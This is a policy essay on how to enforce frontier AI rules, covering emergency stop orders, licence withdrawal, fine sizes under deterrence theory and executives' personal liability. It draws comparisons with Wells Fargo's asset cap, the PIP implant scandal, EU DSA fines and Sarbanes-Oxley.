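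Officials can also use such a power without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government approved a broad launch in July. A company that has just watched a rival lose its best models will probably agree to such a request, and without an order, a court has nothing to review. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for these arrangements in October.

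If the power to stop a model were very narrow, officials would still be tempted to use other laws when it didn't apply. In June, Congress had not given anyone a specific power to stop a dangerous model, so officials who wanted to act against Anthropic used export law, which offered the company less protection than a purpose-built statute could have. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the result mandatory preclearance with even less process than the government's voluntary scheme.

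Some of the people most worried about abuse still want the government to have the power to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei had called for such a power two days before the order.

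Court review alone may not be enough, because judges are cautious when the government invokes national security. In April, in a separate case over the supply-chain label, Anthropic asked an appeals court in Washington to pause the label immediately. The court refused after weighing national security against what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

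The better protection is to let officials act on a fairly low probability of disaster, but require a written technical finding from someone they do not control. In an emergency, the finding could come a few days after the order, which would lapse without it. Under this rule, Commerce could still have taken Fable offline on 12 June, but it would then have had to give Amazon's report to an independent evaluator, who could have run the same prompts on other models and published the result.

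## What does withdrawing a licence or certificate add?

Withdrawing a licence can stop a whole company rather than a single model, and the company then has to regain permission before it can resume. No EU or US law requires a frontier developer to hold a general licence to build or release models, so regulators there currently have no such licence to withdraw. Some critics think the Trump administration created a licensing system anyway in the summer of 2026.

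### Licence, certificate and registration

A licence is permission a company must have before it acts. A certificate is a third party's statement that a company or product meets a standard. Registration tells the authorities who is operating.

| | Who grants or receives it | Grounds for refusal | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority grants it | The company does not meet the conditions | The company must stop the licensed activity |
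| Certificate | An independent assessor grants it | The company or product falls short of the standard | Depends on whether the law or customers demand one |
| Registration | A public authority receives it | Usually only an incomplete filing | The company can normally file again |

Some permissions work like licences but go by other names. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares. A certificate also works like a licence if a manufacturer must have it before selling a product.

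The FRONTIER Act has something close to a voluntary certificate. If an IVO withdrew its approval of a developer's safeguards, the developer could keep operating, so losing the approval would harm the developer only if customers, insurers or officials reacted.

### How withdrawal differs from a stop order

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to name the models it covered and describe what made them dangerous. It would not cover another model that the developer kept on the same poorly secured server as the first, unless the Secretary of Commerce found that this model also posed an imminent risk. A regulator could act against both models at once by withdrawing the developer's licence.

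Withdrawal also changes who has to act next. An emergency order would lapse if the Secretary did nothing, and the developer could resume, whereas a developer that has lost its licence cannot resume until it proves it has fixed the problem. Withdrawal therefore suits failures of the company itself, such as misleading auditors or repeatedly ignoring bad reports. It is harsh if the regulator is slow, so a licensing law should set a deadline for deciding whether to restore permission.

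A licence could also deal with skipped audits. If it expired every year unless the developer filed a current audit report, a developer that skipped the audit would lose its licence without anyone having to sue.

### Registration in current law and bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the statement would include only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the developer would renew it every year. This requirement differs from a safety licence because officials would have no power to reject a statement over poor safeguards.

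A developer operating without a statement would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the requirement, but the developer could comply by filing the form and paying the fee.

New York's version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no approval step either. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires developers to file a statement and renew it every two years, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

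Congress could turn registration into a licence with a short amendment that lets the Under Secretary cancel the registration of a very large developer that has not carried out its IVO's recommendations. The amendment would also legally require developers to fix problems, which the bill does not currently do.

### Does the US already license models in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argued in Lawfare in October 2026 that the US has a "de facto AI model licensing system". His longer article for the Center bases this argument on the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June, the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reportedly lasted until 8 July, and a "voluntary framework" that the administration reportedly finished in August but kept secret.

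Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He added in Lawfare that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Others reached the same view earlier. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay to GPT-5.6 as evidence of an industry-wide policy rather than a quarrel with Anthropic. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the government's testing programme an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime".

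The first objection comes from the president's executive order of 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that, according to the order, nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The think tank CSIS concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration had little appetite for regulation, but it wrote this before the government acted against Anthropic.

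There are also good reasons to think a licensing system would be unlawful. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Harvard Law Review essay on the export controls against Anthropic's models adds that Commerce has no export category for model weights, because in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created one. But a licensing system could still exist in practice, because developers can agree to informal requests that no court reviews.

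A better objection is that licensing normally involves rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Developers have no published test to pass and no clear way to appeal or regain permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Conner seems right that leading developers now need the government's consent in practice, but this arrangement lacks most of the features that would make a licence fair or useful.

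### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early case for licensing in 2023, arguing that fines come after a violation, whereas a licence lets a regulator check safeguards before a model reaches the public. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drugs and banks in this way.

One paper describes two possible licences. A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a model widely, as long as it kept to safety standards. A development licence would apply before training, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. US law already regulates some dangerous research in a similar way: laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register, carry out security checks and accept inspections.

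The paper did not call for immediate licensing. It said licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. Regulators would also need tested standards and expert staff.

*Certified Safe* (2024) aims to turn the idea of licensing into a detailed scheme. It lists supporters including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who both told the Senate they favoured licensing. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed making licences depend on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

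The evidence of danger is stronger than it was in 2023, because models have since broken into real computer systems during tests. It is less clear that other regulation is inadequate, since Illinois's compulsory audits have not started. The tools for identifying dangerous models are also developing. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the June executive order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but set up a government benchmark that a compulsory regime could use for this purpose.

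### The case against licensing

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. A large developer can afford lawyers and a long application, but a new rival may run out of money while it waits. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested subsidies for smaller firms. A high threshold for requiring a licence also helps, but a company would then face the burden just as it became big enough to challenge the leaders.

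Political control is a more serious problem. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could hold models "hostage for political concessions", and prefers voluntary testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Because a licence covers so much of a company's business, an official might win concessions just by hinting at withdrawal. Published conditions and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but a developer might still be too afraid to appeal.

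Review can also be slow. The government took 12 days to clear GPT-5.6 after its limited launch, which is tolerable for one model. But if a review took 90 days and a developer finished a new model every 60, the second model would be ready before the regulator finished reviewing the first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. A regulator could reduce delays by licensing the company rather than each model, though someone would still have to test new models for new dangers.

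### Would a regulator dare to withdraw a licence?

The Center for American Progress counts only three US companies with a clear lead in frontier AI: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them lost its licence, businesses that had built products on its models would suffer for something they did not do. Its rivals might not have enough computing capacity to take on all its customers at once, and they would face less competition afterwards.

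The developer would know that the regulator is reluctant to withdraw its licence. Suppose withdrawal would cost the developer $50 billion, but it sees only a 2% chance that the regulator would go through with it. The expected loss is then $1 billion. A lesser penalty of $5 billion, with a 50% chance of use, carries a larger expected loss of $2.5 billion. Full withdrawal is a weaker threat to bigger companies and to those whose customers depend on them more, because the regulator is less likely to carry it out.

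### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, faced a similar difficulty with Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank. Employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge. On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), it could still take deposits and make loans, so existing customers could keep using the bank. Wells Fargo also replaced some of its directors.

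The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set the conditions for lifting the cap. The bank had 60 days to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk management. It then had to carry out the plans and have outside experts acceptable to the Fed review the results by 30 September 2018. The cap would remain until the Fed was satisfied, and the Fed could add restrictions if progress was poor.

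Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its profit that year by $300 million to $400 million, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). Its chief executive sounded hopeful about meeting the conditions (American Banker, *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*), but the cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve announced on 3 June 2025 that it was removing the cap, after studying the outside reviews and making its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order the following March, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

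The cap gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to improve, and the Fed eventually judged that it had. But the bank was also under orders from two other regulators, so it is hard to say how much the cap achieved by itself. The cap also did not end the bank's troubles. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists other actions against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest.

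An AI regulator could copy the idea by letting a developer keep serving its current models but forbidding it to train or release more capable ones until an outside assessor confirmed that it had fixed its problems. The threat would be believable because customers would lose little at first, and painful because the developer would fall further behind its rivals every month. Seven years of this restriction would probably ruin a frontier developer, so the regulator would have to review progress much faster than the Fed did.

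A limit on AI development would be harder to define than a limit on a bank's assets, because better training methods could produce a more capable model even if the regulator capped computing power. Such a limit would also not reduce the danger from a model already in use, so it suits a developer whose current models are reasonably safe but whose management or security is weak.

### The PIP breast implants

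Wells Fargo could not get its asset cap lifted without an outside review, and an AI developer in the same position would need one too. The review therefore has to be good enough to catch a company that is lying.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, was the "notified body" that assessed Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Notified bodies are private assessors with an official role in EU law. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that a manufacturer can sell a device across the European Economic Area once a notified body has certified its quality system and, where necessary, its design documents.

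PIP had a certificate while it was filling implants with industrial instead of medical silicone. The fraud came to light in 2010, and the French government ordered a recall. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had received the implants, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) puts the number above 400,000.

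TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court ordered it to pay compensation in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015 (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out that national courts would still decide liability under their own differing laws.

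In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, ordered it to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made. Three months later a Paris court rejected many other claims, including claims over implants from before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). France's highest court was still issuing decisions in the case in 2023.

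The power to withdraw PIP's certificate did not protect patients while TÜV was unaware of the fraud. By 2010 the implants were already in people's bodies, much as copies of an open-weight model stay on private computers after a recall. The case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017).

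An auditor who checks only an AI developer's procedures could make the same mistake. Before certifying a developer, the auditor should test some models directly and compare records that would be hard to falsify consistently. If the developer's computers had done far more work than its declared training runs and customer use could explain, the developer might be hiding a model.

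## How large must a fine be to change a developer's behaviour?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. By this test, Illinois's fines are probably too small for every developer the law covers, and the FRONTIER Act's daily fines are too small for the very largest. The EU's maximum could be high enough, but under a similar law the Commission has fined two large online retailers far below the limit.

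### The deterrence condition

A fine deters a breach if the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it is greater than the developer's gain from the breach. The fine must therefore be greater than the gain divided by that probability. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose an auditor finds 80% of breaches, the attorney general sues in half of those cases, and the state wins 70% of its lawsuits. Multiplying these rates gives a probability p of 28%. If only 20% of breaches came to light without an audit, p would be 7%. To deter a breach worth $83 million, the fine would have to exceed about $300 million with the audit and $1.2 billion without it. In this example, the audit deters as much as quadrupling the fine would, provided that heavier fines don't make auditors report less.

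The probability of detection, p, can be low for hidden breaches. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in a given year. A developer that hides a dangerous test result might face similar odds of being caught.

The condition leaves out some costs of a breach, such as lost customers. It also assumes that somebody at the company weighs the fine beforehand, which doesn't happen when the company commits a breach without noticing.

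### When the harm is larger than the company

A fine that removes the profit from a breach may still be much smaller than the harm the breach could do to other people. Suppose skipping a test raises the chance of a $400 billion disaster by one percentage point, for an expected harm of $4 billion. If the developer has a 28% chance of being fined for the breach, the fine would have to be about $14 billion to make it treat that harm as its own cost.

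Lawmakers could instead make the developer pay for the damage after a disaster, but a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that. The extra percentage point of disaster risk therefore costs it only $500 million on average. If skipping the test earned it $833 million, it would gain overall, while everyone else bore an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

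A regulator should fine a developer for the breach itself, before any disaster, while the developer can still pay. But a fine large enough to bankrupt the developer could be dangerous, because a bankrupt company may stop guarding its model weights. Regulators would hesitate to impose such a fine, as they would to withdraw a licence.

Fines also work badly if a developer thinks it is in a race for an enormous prize. Suppose it values winning at $1 trillion, and skipping a test raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. The gain is $10 billion, and with p at 28% the fine would have to exceed $35 billion. A stop order is more useful here because its effect doesn't depend on what the developer thinks the prize is worth.

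### Three penalties for three developers

The following example compares the maximum fines for developers with yearly revenue of $500 million, $5 billion and $50 billion. Each developer skips a test that its own framework promises, and so releases a model a month early. The example assumes that:

- the new model raises revenue by 20%, so the gain is 20% of one month's revenue, ignoring the cost of running the model;
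- the smallest developer earns just over $500 million, which brings it under the Illinois law, and all three have spent enough on AI to fall under the FRONTIER Act;
- a US federal court treats the breach as one violation that lasts a full year;
- the Commission treats the skipped test as a breach of the AI Act;
- €1 is worth about $1.13, the rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

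The percentages are shares of yearly revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Gain from releasing a month early | Illinois: first / later violation | FRONTIER Act: $1 million a day for a year | EU: 3% or €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $8.3 million | $1 million (0.2%) / $3 million (0.6%) | $365 million (73%) | $17 million (3.4%) |
| $5 billion | $83 million | $1 million (0.02%) / $3 million (0.06%) | $365 million (7.3%) | $150 million (3%) |
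| $50 billion | $833 million | $1 million (0.002%) / $3 million (0.006%) | $365 million (0.7%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

The Illinois fine is smaller than the gain in every row, so it would not deter any of the three developers even if they were certain to pay it. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Kwame Raoul, the state's attorney general, conceded when the governor signed the law that $3 million might be too little, though he called it a beginning.

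The FRONTIER Act's fine would deter the smallest developer if it saw more than a 2% chance of paying, and the middle one if it saw more than a 23% chance. It would never deter the largest, whose gain is more than twice the fine. The EU's maximum fine grows with revenue, so it would deter all three at similar probabilities, roughly 50% to 55%. The federal bill's yearly total is higher than the EU's maximum only for developers with revenue below about $12 billion.

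These results depend on the assumed revenue gain and on the violation lasting a year. If the new model raised revenue by only 2%, the smallest developer would gain $0.8 million, and a nearly certain $1 million fine would deter it. If a developer ran the missing test after 30 days, the federal maximum would fall to $30 million, which is less than the middle developer's gain.

### Which revenue should count?

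A law can base the fine on a company's worldwide revenue or only on its revenue from AI. If one developer earns $5 billion, all from AI, and another earns $5 billion from AI and $395 billion from advertising, a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue for the same breach is $150 million for the first and $12 billion for the second. That looks unfair if both gained the same from the breach.

Worldwide revenue is a better base for a maximum fine than AI revenue, because AI revenue is easy to dispute. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software can argue that customers are paying for the software. The regulator can also fine a company well below the maximum if its gain was small. Anthropic's proposal for federal law uses AI revenue as one test of whether a company is covered and worldwide revenue to calculate the penalty.

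Revenue is a poor basis for fining a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little. If a laboratory spent $5 billion a year on AI and earned $100 million, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $3 million. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is higher, but still small relative to the laboratory's spending. A law could set the maximum at 3% of revenue or of AI spending, whichever is higher, which would raise it to $150 million.

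The FRONTIER Act already defines AI spending. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the definition counts money spent on training and modifying models, however the company's accountants record it, as well as spending on security and evaluation. A law that based fines on spending should exclude security and evaluation, because otherwise a developer would raise its own maximum fine by hiring more safety testers.

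### Daily fines and repeat breaches

Daily fines suit continuing breaches, such as failing to hire an auditor. The developer can stop the fine from growing by complying, so it has a reason to act quickly even after the regulator has caught it. Daily fines suit single acts less well. If a developer lies to an auditor in a meeting, it is unclear whether the violation ends with the meeting or continues until the developer corrects the lie.

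A daily fine also has to exceed the developer's daily gain, or the total fine will never exceed the total gain, however long the violation lasts. In the example, the largest developer gains about $28 million for each day it releases early, while the fine is $1 million a day. Even the fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is small next to the developer's total revenue of $137 million a day. An emergency order against a company of that size would have to be backed by criminal penalties and court enforcement.

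Raising the fine for repeat breaches makes sense because a first breach may be an honest mistake, while a second suggests that the first fine was too low. Illinois triples its fine for repeat breaches, but the original fine is so low that the tripled one is still very small. Higher fines for repeat breaches also do little to prevent a first breach that could cause a catastrophe, so the fine for skipping the most important safety tests should be high from the first breach.

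### Who ends up paying?

Shareholders usually bear most of a fine at first. A single fine does not raise the cost of serving the next customer, so a company facing strong rivals can't easily recover the money by raising prices. If only a few companies sell comparable models, customers may pay some of it. In a young company funded by investors, managers may make up the loss by cutting budgets, possibly including the safety team's. The managers who chose to break the rule may lose nothing, which is one reason to consider personal liability.

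Accident victims do not receive the fine. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's court-ordered and voluntary compliance payment projects.

### What the EU has actually fined

Several EU laws base their maximum fines on turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows up to 4%, or €20 million if that is higher, and EU competition law allows up to 10%.

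The DSA is the closest parallel to the AI Act, because it makes the largest platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks". It already applies to OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI therefore faces a higher maximum fine under the DSA for failing to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections than under the AI Act for failing to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

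The table shows six large fines. The shares of turnover are rough, and those for Temu and AliExpress are based on the revenue of the whole parent group.

| Company and law | Fine | Case opened | Decision | Time taken | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, DSA | €120 million | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | Unknown |
| Temu, DSA | €200 million | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months | Under 0.5% |
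| AliExpress, DSA | €550 million | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | Under 0.5% |
| Meta, GDPR | €1.2 billion | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 months | About 1% |
| Google (Shopping), competition law | €2.42 billion | November 2010 | June 2017 | 79 months | About 3% |
| Google (Android), competition law | €4.34 billion | April 2015 | July 2018 | 39 months | About 4.5% |

The €120 million fine on X was the first under the DSA. The Commission based it on the gravity, duration and impact of three breaches, including the misleading use of blue checkmarks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X was private and did not publish its accounts, so outsiders could not tell how close the fine came to the DSA's cap of 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

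Temu's case is especially relevant to AI audits because the company had written a risk assessment and the Commission fined it because the assessment was inadequate. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site. An independent testing organisation bought products there for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A regulator can therefore impose a large fine for an inadequate assessment, at least when it can compare the assessment with independent tests.

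The fine on AliExpress, for failing to assess and reduce similar risks, was a record under the DSA. The Commission treated the law's novelty as a mitigating factor (Lewis Silkin, 2026; Cyprus Mail, 2026). The AI Act's enforcement powers are newer still, so the Commission may reduce its first fines on developers for the same reason.

If the Commission fined the largest developer in the example 0.4% of its revenue, roughly the share the two retailers were fined, the fine would be $200 million. The developer would still gain $633 million by releasing early. The EU's 3% maximum therefore deters large developers only if they expect the Commission to impose a large part of it.

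Delay weakens the fine further. A developer that could earn 10% a year on its money would value a $1.5 billion fine due in two years at about $1.24 billion today. The probability needed to deter the largest developer would rise from 56% to 67%.

Appeals add further delay and may succeed. Google fought the Shopping fine until September 2024, when the EU's highest court upheld it, almost 14 years after the case began. In 2022 a lower EU court cancelled Intel's €1.06 billion fine from 2009 and most of the decision behind it. X's appeal is still pending, and BNN Bloomberg reports that the US government has asked to join it on Elon Musk's side. Such pressure could make the Commission more reluctant to fine American AI developers.

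### Do large fines change conduct?

Some of the better evidence comes from pollution regulation. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut violations across the state's mills by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because fining one mill made the others take the regulator more seriously too. Warnings and other sanctions without a payment had no detectable effect.

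This suggests that even modest fines can work if companies see a regulator use them. But the regulators oversaw many mills and had regular measurements of what each one discharged. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, and it is much harder to measure whether a safety test was good enough.

A small fine can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centres charged parents a small sum for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating lateness as a service they could buy. Companies may not respond as parents do, but a $1 million fine could similarly encourage a large developer to treat a broken safety promise as an ordinary expense.

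The record under the DSA is mixed so far. After its fine, Temu had to submit a plan to fix its risk assessment, which the Commission accepted in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform, "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, and a study of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the company also promised stronger action on several violations.

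Three weeks later, the Commission announced a second preliminary finding against Temu, over its measures to reduce the risk. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it criticised weak content moderation and ineffective checks on products. The finding shows that a company can promise a better risk assessment while the regulator still considers its safeguards poor. It doesn't prove that the fine failed, because the Commission may have been looking at conduct from before May.

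Meta's case raises more doubt about whether the threat of a fine is enough. The DSA requires Meta to assess its risks and undergo an independent audit, and breaking the rules can bring a fine of 6% of turnover. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) nonetheless reports evidence that the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely the same over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest this. The European Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and had not reached a final decision by early December 2026, so Meta may reasonably have thought a fine was unlikely or far away.

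None of these cases shows what the companies would have done without a fine. The Commission also ordered Temu to submit its plan, so an improvement could come from the order rather than the €200 million fine. X's fine, the first under the DSA, was only a year old in December 2026, and no regulator had yet fined a developer for a bad frontier AI audit. A better test would compare companies before and after a rival is fined, on a measure they can't easily manipulate, such as how many promised safety tests they complete before release. The yearly audits in Illinois could eventually supply that data.

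## Should executives be personally liable?

Executives should probably be personally liable for misleading an auditor or defying a stop order, because they choose to do those things. Punishing them for a bad audit result is harder to justify, because even a careful executive can receive one. The EU's AI Act and the laws in California, New York and Illinois penalize the developer rather than its managers. The FRONTIER Act would add prison terms, but only for people who wilfully break an emergency order.

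### Why a company fine may not deter its managers

Personal liability matters most for hired managers, who bear little of a company fine. Suppose a hired chief executive owns 0.1% of a developer and will receive a $5 million bonus if a model comes out a month early, which means skipping a test. If the Commission fines the company $1.5 billion, the executive's share of the loss is $1.5 million, so skipping the test pays even if the fine is certain. With a 28% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to cost the executive personally about $18 million to cancel out the bonus. A founder with a 10% stake would lose $150 million from the same company fine.

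One practitioner told GRIP, a compliance news service, that boards lose interest when they hear about company fines but pay attention when their members could be penalized personally. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority banned one executive partly for fostering a culture that treated fines as an acceptable cost of doing business, according to Mondaq.

### Four forms of personal liability

- Certification: the executive signs a statement, for example that a report is accurate, and is liable for signing it while knowing it is false.
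- A duty to take reasonable steps: the executive is responsible for part of the business, and is liable for a breach there that reasonable steps could have prevented. Nobody has to prove that the executive wanted the breach to happen.
- A ban from office: a regulator or court bars the person from senior jobs in the industry.
- Criminal punishment: a court can fine or imprison the executive, usually after prosecutors prove a guilty state of mind.

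Laws often combine these forms. A false certificate, for instance, can also be a crime.

### What the AI laws and bills contain

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order or directs someone else to violate it could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. An executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running would therefore be guilty even if they didn't operate it themselves. The civil penalty of up to $10 million a day could also apply to individuals, because the order binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it.

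An executive who believed a final order was unlawful would have to obey it while the developer challenged it in court. The bill does not let a defendant contest a final order's validity in an enforcement case.

The bill's other penalties fall only on the developer. An executive who told staff to skip a promised test or hide documents from an IVO would face no personal penalty under the bill, although the general federal crime of lying to the government might cover a false filing. The bill requires an IVO's lead partner to certify that the IVO's report is accurate and omits nothing material, but it doesn't require anyone at the developer to sign the reply. Congress could fix this by requiring the chief executive to sign it.

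The EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the companies that provide them. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, but the Code includes no personal penalties. The penalties in the three state laws also fall on the developer.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much harsher. It would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Experts could disagree about whether today's models already fit that description.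 Long prison sentences should be reserved for violations of a clearer rule, such as an emergency order requiring a named developer to stop a specific activity.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: signing the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

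Section 906 requires another certificate. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. In the first major case, over fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, one of them, Weston Smith, to charges that included false certification. But in 2005 a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him.

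Research on the effects is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the law passed, but did more to make their results look better through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't separate the effect of certification from that of the rest of the law, but it still suggests a danger for AI. If executives had to certify only test scores, developers might train models to pass those tests without making them safer.

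Investors' reactions are also unclear. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their companies' accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear effect on share prices, while *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found that prices rose.

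Section 304 of the Act deals more directly with the bonus in the example above. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Commission can make the chief executive and finance chief return a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares. An AI law could similarly require executives to return a bonus paid for a release that broke the developer's framework.

### The UK's rules for senior managers in finance

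After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission found that an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" protected bank executives, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. So many people shared each decision that regulators struggled to hold any one of them responsible.

The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators must approve each appointment and can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

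The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has seldom punished anyone under its senior managers regime. It opened 34 investigations involving senior managers in the regime's first four and a half years, according to its *Freedom of Information* response. From 2022 to October 2024 it took action in two senior-manager cases and closed 28 without action, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024). The FCA's chief executive wants no more than a third of the cases it opens to close without action.

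Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, received the first fine, of £642,430, in 2018 (GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*) for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblower's letter. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run TSB's new computer system before the bank moved its customers to it, and many of them then lost access to their accounts. An AI executive might make a similar mistake by accepting a team's assurance that a safeguard worked and not asking for evidence.

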